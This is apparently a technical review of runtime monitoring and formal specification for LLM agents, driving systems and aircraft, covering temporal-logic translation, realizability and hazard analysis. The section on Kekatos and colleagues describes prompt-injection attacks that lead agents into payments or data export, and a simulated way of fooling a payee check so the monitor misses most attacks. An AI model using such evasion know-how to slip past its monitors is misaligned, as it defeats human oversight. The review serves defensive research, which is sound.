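The warning looks like the most useful setting, since it left fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. But 14% is far too many unsafe runs when an unsafe run means a fire. Stopping at 0.9 prevents most unsafe runs, but largely by keeping the agent from doing its tasks.

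They also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and uses no language model. The monitor warned of all the violations in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds in advance. But the longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, and at that threshold the monitor also raised false alarms in every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms and the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but the average warning in one red-light scenario was 0.01 seconds. Calculating the probability takes about 0.1 seconds, so that warning would come too late.

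The probabilities are estimated from only 30 recorded runs per scenario. According to the paper's analysis, ensuring with 95% confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true value takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, adding one to every count made the required number of runs impractically large, so the researchers left the counts unadjusted. Any move that didn't occur in the recorded drives is therefore treated as impossible, and 30 drives are likely to miss a rare move that leads to a crash.

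ProbGuard needs no safe or unsafe labels from users, so careless approvals can't corrupt it. But it depends entirely on the experts' definition of "unsafe". Its probabilities also come from runs of a particular agent, so they may no longer apply if developers replace the language model.

### What the log leaves out

Even a well-chosen formula is of little use if the trace lacks the events it refers to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues examined this problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) by running an existing monitor, MonPoly, on runs that others had recorded to study attacks on agents. In many of these attacks, the attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads while working. The formulas were in a temporal logic that can refer to elapsed time and to data, such as the payee of a transfer.

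The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. On AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. On STAC, a collection of 483 multi-step attacks, they flagged 71.8%.

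Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" is always false, and the rule "always, if the agent pays, somebody approved it earlier" becomes "the agent never pays". A list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where harmless work also involves payments, the five rules flagged 79% of the harmless runs.

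A formula can do better when the trace contains relevant history. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that allows transfers to payees who already appear in the account's records. They then worked out what a monitor could check in the banking runs with more or less information in the trace:

| The trace records | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
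| Actions only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also where the payee's details came from | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |
| Also times | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |

Taking the payee into account nearly halves the false alarms but makes the rule miss some attacks. The reduction in false alarms was measured on only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o, but in 700 harmless runs with various models, the new rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

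Knowing where the payee's details came from seems to add nothing only because nobody had tampered with these traces. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to make an unknown payee look familiar to the monitor. When the researchers simulated this, the simple check missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and a similar check on email recipients missed 99%. They then changed the rule to trust only details returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the simulated attack completely without changing any verdict on the original traces. It would not stop an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

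The step that turns tool names into predicates can also introduce errors. The researchers' program recognised approvals by keywords, including "ack" for "acknowledge". This also matched "slack", so adding somebody to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this and some similar mistakes, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Three other monitoring programs agreed with MonPoly on all 347 attacks it flagged in STAC, but this comparison could not have revealed a keyword error because all four programs received the same converted events.

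Better logging alone would not supply the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so they can't approve anything later. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 runs contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the agent has to ask before changing anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an approval before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

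Kekatos and colleagues propose that future traces record twelve things for every event, including the time, the source of the data, the state before and after, and an identifier linking each approval to its action. With such traces, a monitor could check whether somebody approved a particular deletion within the last hour, but it would still accept the approval of a user who clicked "allow" without reading the command.

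## Engineering requirements: from sentences to temporal logic

A written requirement can cover dangers that no recorded run contains, but it must be translated into a formula before a monitor can check it. Language models now produce such formulas in seconds, but an ordinary sentence often has several reasonable translations. One example is this requirement for a car with a camera: "If the camera loses the lane, the vehicle shall slow down within two seconds until the lane is found."

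Suppose the vocabulary contains the speed and three yes/no predicates. *Lost* is true while the lane detector reports no lane, *found* is true while it reports one, and *slowing* is true when the car is slower than it was a second ago. An engineer could defend any of these formulas, in which "within 2 s" means "eventually" with a time limit:

- Steady braking: always, if *lost* has just become true, then within 2 s (*slowing* until *found*).
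- Repeated braking: always, if *lost* has just become true, then (within 2 s *slowing*) until *found*.
- Low speed: always, if *lost* has just become true, then within 2 s (speed below 15 m/s until *found*).

Under steady braking, the car must start to brake within two seconds and keep braking. Under repeated braking, it must never go more than two seconds without braking. These two formulas differ only in the position of the brackets. The low-speed formula takes "slow down" to mean reaching a safe speed. Here is a run on which they disagree:

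| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | found | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | found |
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Slowing | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The run satisfies repeated braking. It violates steady braking because the car stops slowing at second 4, and it violates the low-speed formula because the car is still moving at 17 m/s at second 3. A car that loses the lane while driving through town at a constant 10 m/s violates both braking formulas but satisfies the low-speed one.

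The formulas also have possibly unintended consequences. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after five seconds. If the lane is still missing, the stationary car soon violates both braking formulas because it can't slow down any further. All three formulas also require the lane to reappear eventually, since "p until q" holds only if q becomes true. The sentence probably doesn't mean that. A weaker operator, "p until q, or p forever", removes this requirement and turns each formula into a safety property.

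### Conditions, signals and structure

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates translation into three tasks. Lifting replaces the conditions in the sentence with placeholders, which here gives "if A, B within two seconds until C". Grounding ties each placeholder to a condition in the system. For example, A could mean that the detector reports no lane, that its confidence has fallen below 0.5, or that one of the two lane markings is missing. The third task is to choose the temporal operators and nest them correctly. The repeated-braking formula differs from the steady-braking formula in structure, and the low-speed formula differs from it in grounding.

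Most translation tools produce LTL, which can express "within two seconds" only by counting steps of a trace with a fixed sampling rate. STL can express time limits directly. He, Bartocci and colleagues (2022, *DeepSTL*) trained a neural network to translate English into STL. They generated random formulas and matching English sentences by computer because public requirement documents are scarce. To make the formulas realistic, they first analysed about 130 published ones. One pattern, used in electronics to describe a digital signal that tracks another, has almost the same structure as the steady-braking formula.

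### How the tools divide the work

An early tool based on large language models, *nl2spec* (2023), links fragments of the sentence to fragments of the formula. A user can correct one mistranslated fragment, such as "until the lane is found", without rewriting the rest. On 36 hard sentences, OpenAI's Codex model translated 44.4% correctly on its own and 86.1% after users had corrected fragments.

*NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the specific conditions in its training data with placeholders. It trains a small translation model on 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, so that the model would learn structures such as "if A, then B until C" regardless of whether A concerns a lane or an office email.

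Req2LTL, presented in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to break the requirement into a tree, which a conventional program then converts into a formula by fixed rules. For the lane sentence, the tree might have "always" at the top, the if-then relation below it, and "until" further down. The formula is always well formed, but it will be wrong if the language model gets the tree wrong.

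Using GPT-4o, Req2LTL translated 88.4% of 112 spacecraft requirements correctly. Accuracy fell to 65.2% without the tree and to 58.9% when the model had to produce the whole tree at once instead of working from the outside in, so the tree helped only when the model built it in stages.

LTLGuard makes small models usable, so a company can keep confidential requirements on its own computers. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their tool restricts the model to symbols that the grammar allows at each point, shows it similar solved examples, and returns parser errors for correction. A logic solver then checks whether any trace can satisfy the result, which also exposes conflicts between requirements. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 10% to as much as 92.8%, but the share of correct ones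 rose only from 7.1% to 40%. The solver would accept all three lane formulas, because each has at least one trace that satisfies it.

The solved examples can settle ambiguous wording. For instance, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can require c when both a and b are false, or when at least one is. LTLGuard followed whichever reading the stored example used. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, but an error in an example would also carry over into new translations.

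*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate formulas by the traces they accept. It obtains four candidates by running two language models at two levels of randomness, then converts each into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. Comparing the automata yields traces on which the candidates disagree, such as the lane run above. Language models acting as judges classify each trace as fitting the sentence or not, and the generators revise their formulas accordingly. The method relies on the sensible assumption that judging one trace is easier than writing a complete formula.

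On four cleaned-up benchmarks, NeuroSTAR translated between 75.8% and 94.1% of sentences correctly. The same models, given five examples and no feedback, scored between 0.7 percentage points higher and 5.4 points lower than NeuroSTAR, so most of the accuracy comes from the models themselves. If all four candidates share a mistake, no trace can distinguish them and the loop stops with the wrong formula. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because in their tests the models were much less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a right one.

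### What the statistical guarantee covers

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates sentences into temporal logic formulas for robots and lets the user choose a success rate, such as 95%. It builds each formula one operator or condition at a time. At each step, the tool asks a language model several times what should come next and counts how often it gives each answer. Because models are often confident in wrong answers, the tool uses conformal prediction instead of simply taking the most frequent answer. This statistical method sets a cutoff using sentences whose correct formulas are known.

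As a simplified example, suppose that for 95% of those sentences the correct answer made up at least a fifth of the responses at every step. The tool then keeps every answer that makes up at least a fifth of the responses. If only one remains, it goes into the formula. If several remain, the tool consults a second language model and keeps the answers that both models support. If there are still several, the user chooses one, or stops the translation if none is right.

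Formally, the guarantee is

P(formula is equivalent to the instruction) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user accepts. The probability covers new instructions drawn from the same distribution as the known ones. With α = 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 formulas may be wrong, and the guarantee does not identify them. Nor does it apply to each kind of sentence separately. If 4% of the instructions contain "unless" and the tool gets every one of those wrong, it can still meet the 95% target.

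The guarantee no longer holds if engineers calibrate the tool on warehouse instructions and then use it for road traffic. Sundarsingh and colleagues report good experimental results on some shifts of this kind, but the guarantee does not cover them. The success rate also includes the user's help, so it depends on the user choosing correctly. In one comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The guarantee covers whether the formula matches the instruction, not whether the robot's camera recognises the red box in the formula.

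### Why the same formula gets different scores

Researchers measure translation accuracy in several ways, and the results can be far apart. Ma and colleagues report four measures for the 112 spacecraft requirements, all with GPT-4o:

| Method | Well formed | Conditions found | Text similarity (0 to 1) | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 89.3% | 98.5% | 0.76 | 43.8% |
| NL2TL's prompting method | 94.6% | 98.1% | 0.85 | 65.2% |
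| Req2LTL | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.96 | 88.4% |

A well-formed formula may still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the tool's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same gap across many studies and warns that a wrong formula can let an unsafe plan pass the check.

Comparing the text of two formulas is an unreliable way to tell whether they mean the same thing. "Always, if *lost*, then *slowing*" and "never *lost* without *slowing*" are equivalent but fail an exact text match. The steady-braking and repeated-braking formulas have almost identical text but give opposite verdicts on the run above. Ma and colleagues also use "exact match" in two senses. For the spacecraft requirements, it means logical equivalence as judged by two experts, while for their academic benchmarks it means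 identical text.

Logical equivalence is a stricter test of meaning, because two formulas are equivalent only if they agree on every possible trace. However, it needs a reference formula, and an ambiguous sentence has more than one reasonable reference. Andresel and colleagues' best setup scored 50% on the 36 hard sentences when only the expert's reading counted and 63.9% when they also accepted other plausible readings. Those scores exclude stored examples that resembled the test sentences; with them included, the scores were 75% and 77.8%.

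Saha and colleagues found an even larger effect when they removed sentences whose timing could be read in two ways. In one collection, the score for simple prompting rose from 76.5% to 97.4%. They also found that in another collection, 76% of the test pairs appeared word for word in the training data.

The reference formula can itself be questionable. One of the spacecraft requirements requires a navigation system to average the angles from two modules "unless" it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. GPT-4o wrote, in effect, "always, if both modules are active and neither exception applies, the output is the average". Ma and colleagues count this as wrong because their reference reads "always, if both modules are active, the output is the average until an exception occurs". But if two-module operation can end only through one of the exceptions, a monitor would detect the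 same violations with either formula, so GPT-4o's is at least as good for that purpose. The reference only adds the requirement that an exception must eventually occur.

Agreement on traces is the easiest measure to apply, but its value depends on which traces are used. For example, formulas for steady braking and repeated braking agree on a run in which the car brakes continuously until the lane reappears. Saha and colleagues tested NeuroSTAR on Virginia's driving laws, for which no reference formulas exist. For each formula, they took one shortest trace that violated it and asked people whether the trace also broke the law. The answer was yes for 89 of 106 sections. They acknowledge that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct.

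Their own showcase example shows how much the check can overlook. Virginia drivers must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. The generated formula requires only that the driver "eventually" stops at the roadside and remains there until the vehicle has gone. A driver who ignores the siren and parks at the roadside at the end of the trip satisfies this formula, because the emergency vehicle has passed by then. Checking a trace that the formula rejects can't reveal violations that the formula accepts, and a safety monitor using the formula would miss those violations.

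### Six models on fifteen requirements

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, August 2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements chosen from seven real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, with two solved examples in the prompt. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the meaning of all 450 formulas by hand, using their own translations as a guide but accepting other correct ones.

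| Model | Correct formulas | Requirements with at least one correct formula in five | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 69% | 93% | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% | 0.43 |

The top two models differ by one formula in 75, and a single requirement accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It does show that general-purpose models without special training get most such requirements right. The five-attempt column is less useful in practice because somebody still has to recognise the correct formula among the five.

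Self-consistency is the share of pairs among the five attempts that match in structure. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least self-consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Engineers therefore can't use self-consistency to judge whether an answer is correct.

The hardest requirement looked simple. It permits a manual override except during two operating conditions, called EMCON and HERO, but only 5 of 30 attempts were correct. A typical wrong answer was "always, if automatic selection is active and neither condition applies, the override is permitted at the next step". When either condition applies, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whether or not the override is permitted. A monitor using this formula would therefore miss an override permitted during EMCON or HERO, which the requirement forbids. The correct formula reverses the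 implication, so that if the override is permitted, neither condition applies. Several models made this mistake, so a method that compares their answers could miss it.

In another requirement, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models often translated only one half, and 8 of 30 attempts were correct. By contrast, all 30 attempts were correct for a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard. In that requirement, a failed connection is followed by retries until one of several things happens, which corresponds closely to "if" and "until".

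Long sentences are thus not necessarily hard to translate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, formula complexity and the nesting depth of temporal operators predicted failure more consistently than sentence length did.

### A named condition is not a detected lane

Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that models might do better if engineers supplied the conditions in advance. Badly formed conditions accounted for 29 of the errors they recorded, often because a model had combined several behaviours in one predicate. Supplying the conditions would probably raise the score, but the test would no longer measure grounding.

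VLTL-Bench, the dataset that English and colleagues built, shows how much this matters. It contains thousands of computer-generated sentences about a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. Each comes with its correct conditions and formula, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. English and colleagues could therefore score each step separately. These are the best results for each:

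| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the conditions | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Temporal structure, conditions supplied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every condition in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Complete translation | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The small model from NL2TL made no mistakes when the conditions were supplied, but about half of the translations failed when the system also had to ground them. The language models used for grounding were older and mostly small, so current ones would probably do better.

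The last two rows are inconsistent. If at most 13% of the warehouse sentences had all their conditions grounded correctly, 46.2% can't have had a completely correct formula. The scores for complete translations are almost identical to the share of formulas that classified both sample traces correctly, so they probably measure agreement on two traces. In that case, either many wrong formulas were counted as correct or the grounding score was too strict.

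Ma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about what is difficult. In their test, GPT-4o found nearly all the conditions but failed on the structure. The two results are compatible because the tests use different kinds of sentences. Spacecraft requirements are long and nested, and they refer to operating modes and variables that the software already contains. VLTL-Bench uses only 43 sentence structures but disguises the names, for example by calling a bench a "long chair". High accuracy on one test is therefore poor evidence of high accuracy on the other.

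Neither test covers the kind of grounding that a learned system needs. In VLTL-Bench, grounding means choosing the right name from a list, which for the lane sentence would mean matching "the camera loses the lane" to *lost*. A neural network's output then determines whether *lost* is true. If the network classifies a line of tar as a lane marking, *lost* stays false, and the monitor raises no alarm while the car follows the tar.

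A flickering detector causes a subtler failure. If it reports a lane for a single frame every 1.9 seconds and nothing in between, each of those frames makes *found* true less than two seconds after the lane was lost. The car can then satisfy the steady-braking and low-speed formulas while driving at full speed indefinitely. Only the repeated-braking formula would catch this, because it requires the car to slow within two seconds of every moment without a lane. An engineer could require *found* to hold for a full second before it counts, but would have to know how the detector behaves to think of it, because the original sentence contains no hint of the problem.

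A simple formula can also contain a predicate that is hard to evaluate. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists offences such as speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR reduced it to "never drive aggressively" and treated aggressive driving as a single yes/no condition. Saha and colleagues had used a language model to compile 352 such conditions from the driving code, and they name missing conditions as the main limitation of their results. To use this formula in a monitor, somebody would have to write or train a detector for aggressive driving, which would require the list of offences that the translation left out.

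## Aerospace requirement sets: conflicts, empty truths and gaps

Even if every requirement is translated faithfully into a formula, the formulas may contradict one another, never apply, or fail to cover a danger. These are faults of the whole set, so checking translations one at a time won't find them. Engineers have looked for such faults in the ten Lockheed Martin challenge problems, which the company's aeronautics division created to test verification tools. Each problem combines a Simulink model with requirements in plain English. One of the ten models is a small neural network, and the others include two autopilots and a sensor monitor. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) formalised the requirements with FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool.

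### English with fixed meanings

The engineer rewrites each requirement in FRETish, a restricted English, so FRET doesn't have to infer the meaning of free text as a language model does. A FRETish requirement has up to six fields: the scope (such as "in landing mode"), the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. In 2020 there were eight kinds of scope, two of condition and seven of timing, giving 112 combinations, each with its own formula template. The Lockheed requirements needed only seven of these combinations, and 75% of the formalisations used the simplest, "the component shall always satisfy R".

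The engineer can still choose the wrong template. One autopilot requirement covers roll hold, a mode that keeps the aircraft at a set roll angle. If the aircraft is rolled by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot must set the angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. The researchers first wrote this as an "if" condition with an immediate response, which FRETish requires only at the moment the condition becomes true. In FRET's simulator, they saw that the formula accepted a run in which the condition held for two steps but the response came only at the first. They had not intended to allow this, and after another attempt they settled on "when in roll hold mode, the autopilot shall immediately satisfy ...".

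FRET can produce formulas that refer only to the present and the past, such as "at every step so far, if roll hold is on and was off one step ago, then ...". These suit a monitor because it can evaluate them at every step without waiting for later steps. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), FRET can also translate requirements into monitors for Copilot, a runtime monitoring tool. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues used FRET to generate monitors for a concept aircraft with rotors for lift and wings for cruise flight.

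Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues then ran the model checker Kind 2, which tries to prove that no run of a model violates a formula. It found a violation of the roll-hold requirement. The aircraft rolled from 0 to −90 degrees in the same step that the mode engaged, and the autopilot set the angle to 0 instead of −30 because the model used the roll angle from the previous step. The researchers rewrote the requirement to use the previous step's angle, and Kind 2 proved the new version. They attribute the original violation to the model, so the new version is useful as a diagnosis. But it would make a bad monitor because it no longer includes the 30-degree limit. If the aircraft was rolled by 60 degrees one step earlier, the new version requires the autopilot to hold 60.

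### What became of 74 requirements

The researchers formalised 69 of the 74 requirements. Of the other five, two were too unclear for even the team's control engineer to interpret. One needed a condition that persists for ten seconds, which FRETish could not express. One was trivial, and one concerned something outside the model.

Kind 2 could analyse 64 of the 69 requirements. It proved 23, found violations of 23 and left 18 undecided. The other five all concerned the complete simulation of an aircraft with its autopilot, which contains a circular dependency that Kind 2 does not support. For the autopilot problem, the researchers got verdicts on every requirement confined to the roll autopilot but on none about the whole aircraft. The missing verdicts matter for safety because many dangers appear only at the level of the whole aircraft.

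A reported violation can come from a faulty model, a faulty requirement or the analysis itself. Kind 2 does not handle trigonometric functions, so the researchers assumed only that a cosine lies between −1 and 1. The tool then returned a counterexample in which the cosine of 0 was 0. Six of the 23 violations belong to a problem where such simplifications produced nonsensical counterexamples, so fewer than 23 may be genuine.

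The neural network has two inputs, one output and two hidden layers. One of its four requirements is that for 200 seconds, whenever the inputs match those in a reference table, the output is within 0.01 of the table's value. Neither Kind 2 nor a second tool returned an answer for any of the four. A monitor could still check the table requirement easily, since it only has to compare two numbers, but the check would not cover inputs between the table's entries.

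### Consistent, yet impossible to obey

A set of properties is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. For example, "always, the brake is on" and "always, the brake is off" are inconsistent. A consistency check is useful but weak, because a trace also records the system's surroundings, and the solver can choose surroundings in which the properties never conflict.

Suppose a car has two rules:

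- Obstacle ahead: brake at the next step.
- Car close behind: do not brake at the next step.

They are consistent. If an obstacle appears at step 1 and a car comes close behind at step 5, the car can brake at step 2 and leave the brake off at step 6. But the car doesn't choose when obstacles and other drivers appear:

| Obstacle ahead | Car close behind | Permitted at the next step |
|---|---|---|
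| No | No | Brake on or off |
| Yes | No | Brake on |
| No | Yes | Brake off |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Realizability asks whether some system could obey all the rules whatever its surroundings do. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define it through viable states. A state *s* is viable if, for every input *a* that the assumptions allow, there is a next state *s*′ that obeys the rules and is itself viable:

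Viable(*s*) = for all *a*: if A(*s*, *a*), then for some *s*′: G(*s*, *a*, *s*′) and Viable(*s*′).

A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and G for the rules. The set is realizable if the system can start in a viable state. In the example, *a* represents whether there is an obstacle and whether a car is close, and *s*′ represents whether the brake is on. When there is an obstacle and a car is close, no *s*′ satisfies both rules, so no state is viable.

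A monitor for these rules will raise an alarm in the last row whatever the car does, and an enforcing monitor will have no permitted action left. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority, for example by changing the second to "car close behind and no obstacle ahead: do not brake". An engineer could instead add the assumption that the two conditions never coincide. This makes the set formally realizable, because the rules no longer restrict the car once the assumption fails. But the conditions can still coincide in real traffic, so the monitor would at least have to check the assumption too.

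The Lockheed requirements contain the same kind of conflict. One autopilot must change from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control, and from transition to nominal when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. All three conditions can be true at once. The researchers found the conflict in 2020 when Kind 2 reported that the model violated the second rule. Once they restricted that rule to times when the pilot is not in control, Kind 2 proved it.

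The 2021 realizability check found conflicts in this set from the requirements alone, without a model. To make it faster, Mavridou, Katis and colleagues first split a set into groups that share no output, since rules about different outputs can't conflict if their assumptions concern only the inputs. The 13 requirements for this autopilot fell into three groups, two of them unrealizable. The split reduced the running time of one algorithm from 25 minutes to under 7 seconds. It also helps engineers locate conflicts. In a set of 12 requirements for a liquid mixer, the only unrealizable group had three requirements. Two of them conflicted because the start button opens a valve, the emergency button closes it, and no requirement covered an operator pressing both at once.

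In NASA's specification for a flight control system, one supposed guarantee mentioned only inputs, which no system can guarantee.

Two of the six Lockheed problems in the 2021 paper were realizable and one was not. For the other three, including the neural network, the check was inconclusive. The general problem is undecidable when variables can take infinitely many values, and many of the formulas were non-linear. The check also covers only the physics written into the formulas, so a rule that a car must stop within one step from 20 m/s is realizable if no formula connects speed to braking.

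### Rules that never apply

"Whenever p, then q" is true if p never occurs. Suppose a car has a top speed of 180 km/h and the property is "whenever the speed exceeds 300 km/h, the car warns the driver". The car satisfies this property even if it has no way to warn the driver. Logicians call this vacuity, and the test for it is whether p can ever occur. When Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues applied this test to the aircraft with autopilot, they found a mode that the model could never reach. Any requirement that applies only in that mode is true of the model regardless of what it requires, so proving it does not show that the aircraft would behave correctly in that mode.

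Learned components make vacuity more likely, because the condition p is often the component's own output. For example, a lane detector that mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking never triggers the rule about a lost lane. The neural network's table requirement has a similar weakness. Measured inputs may never exactly match a table entry, and then the network can output anything without violating the requirement. A monitor should therefore count how often each condition occurs, because a month without alarms is reassuring only if the condition occurred often.

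Adding a probability to a requirement can also make it vacuously true. A trained detector will sometimes be wrong, so engineers may require it to work with a probability of at least 0.9. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds a probability field to FRET, and one design question was where to put it to avoid vacuous truth. Suppose a collision threatens in 5% of all moments and the detector misses every one. "If a collision threatens, the detector reports it" is still true in the other 95% of moments, so the detector passes if the probability applies to the whole sentence. It fails if the probability applies only to the second half, so that the requirement reads "whenever a collision threatens, the detector reports it with a probability of at least 0.9."

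*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) used this stricter form for a robot that helps people get dressed. But FRET's realizability check does not yet support probabilities and drops them, so engineers can write such requirements but can't yet check them for conflicts. Such a requirement also isn't a property of a single trace. One missed collision doesn't violate it, so a monitor would have to estimate the detection rate over many runs.

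### Breaking the system on purpose

A set can pass all three checks and still permit dangerous behaviour. To test for this, engineers can insert faults into a simulated system and count how many of them violate at least one property. Software testers call this mutation testing. Here is an invented example with the single property "obstacle ahead: brake at the next step":

| Deliberate fault | Property |
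|---|---|
| The car never brakes | Violated |
| The car brakes one step late | Violated |
| The car brakes too gently and hits the obstacle | Satisfied |
| The car also brakes on an empty road | Satisfied |

The set covers two of the four faults (50%). The third fault shows that it needs a property about the distance to the obstacle, and the fourth shows that it needs one about unnecessary braking.

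For a learned system, the most informative fault to inject is often in the detector. Suppose an engineer makes the detector unable to detect pedestrians. If "obstacle ahead" refers to the simulator's true positions, the car violates the property as soon as it fails to brake for a pedestrian. If "obstacle ahead" refers to the detector's output, the car satisfies the property even when it fails to brake, because the detector never reports the pedestrian. The test has then exposed a gap that no proof about the formula would show.

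The formula "false" would give full coverage, since every fault violates it, so the properties must also hold on the system without the inserted faults. This is harder to ensure with a trained network than with conventional code, because the original network already makes mistakes and the engineer needs runs in which it made none. Coverage below 100% may be acceptable, because some inserted faults are harmless, such as one that makes braking slightly firmer.

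### Complete relative to what

Completeness can mean that the rules settle what the system must do in every situation. The two braking rules in the table leave a gap, because when there is no obstacle and no close car, the brake may be on or off. A solver can find such gaps, though many are intentional.

A set of safety properties should count as complete when every danger violates at least one of them, but engineers can measure this only against a list. For a list of faults, the measure is the coverage just described. For a list of hazards, it is the share of hazards that at least one property guards against. If an engineer lists 40 hazards and has properties for 36 of them, the set is 90% complete relative to that list.

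No check on the formulas can find a hazard that nobody listed. The braking rules are consistent, and realizable after the repair, whether or not the car can catch fire, because fire isn't in their vocabulary. Checks can reveal overlooked combinations of things already in the vocabulary, such as the two buttons on the mixer. Search tools have a similar limit. NASA's presentation *AI Verification Tools* describes AdaStress, which uses reinforcement learning to find failures of large neural networks and other black-box systems. In a case study, it found previously unknown failure conditions. But somebody has to define failure before the search can start, so it finds new ways to reach a known kind of harm.

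### The reply from hazard analysis

Safety engineers would answer that they don't write the list from memory. In a hazard analysis, they go through a model of the system part by part and apply a fixed set of guide words to each. The analysis of the dressing robot used five, which can be illustrated with a car's brake command:

- Omission: the command never comes.
- Commission: it comes when nothing is ahead.
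- Early: it comes while the obstacle is still far away.
- Late: it comes too late to stop.
- Value: it asks for too little force.

The analysts also went through the dressing task stage by stage and asked what the person might do wrong. An earlier study had derived 146 requirements from this work. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote all of them in FRETish, which produced only 117 different formulas because separate hazards sometimes led to the same rule. For example, two hazards in which the user gets in the robot's way both led to "when a collision threatens, pause and remind the user". The researchers kept the links from each formula to its hazards, so an engineer who later wants to loosen a rule can see every hazard it protects against.

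This is a serious reply because it offers a procedure that others can repeat and criticise, instead of relying on someone to think of the issue. The dressing robot example also shows the limits of this approach.

A hazard can have a formula that doesn't guard against it. One requirement was that the robot listens for the user's voice while it plays audio, and another was that it stops the audio when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, in effect "when the robot detects speech during audio, it stops the audio". A robot with a broken microphone never detects speech, so it satisfies this formula. The listening requirement therefore counts as formalised even though nothing enforces it.

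The hazard analysis did not supply the numbers needed to formalize vague requirements, so the researchers used values from a domain expert's experience in laboratory experiments. They turned "in a timely manner" into 30 seconds for corrective action, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions into a probability of 0.9. If detections are independent, a robot that just meets the accuracy requirement has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten potential collisions (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

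Analyzing hazards separately also tends to produce conflicting requirements, because the remedy for one hazard can cause another. For example, braking to avoid a crash ahead can cause one from behind. One rule for the dressing robot required it to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk, while two others required it to use several kinds of input before confirming. The researchers proposed a repair but did not report whether it removed the conflict. They also checked realizability separately for each category of requirement, so the check could not find conflicts between, say, a safety rule and a communication rule. In several categories, the requirements were unrealizable because they lacked assumptions about the robot's initial state, not because they conflicted.

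Guide words apply only to what the system model contains, which is their most basic limit. If the model of a car has no trailer, none of the five words will make anyone think of a trailer swinging into the next lane. For a learned detector, "omission" produces the hazard "the detector fails to report a pedestrian", but it doesn't show for which lighting or clothing this will happen.

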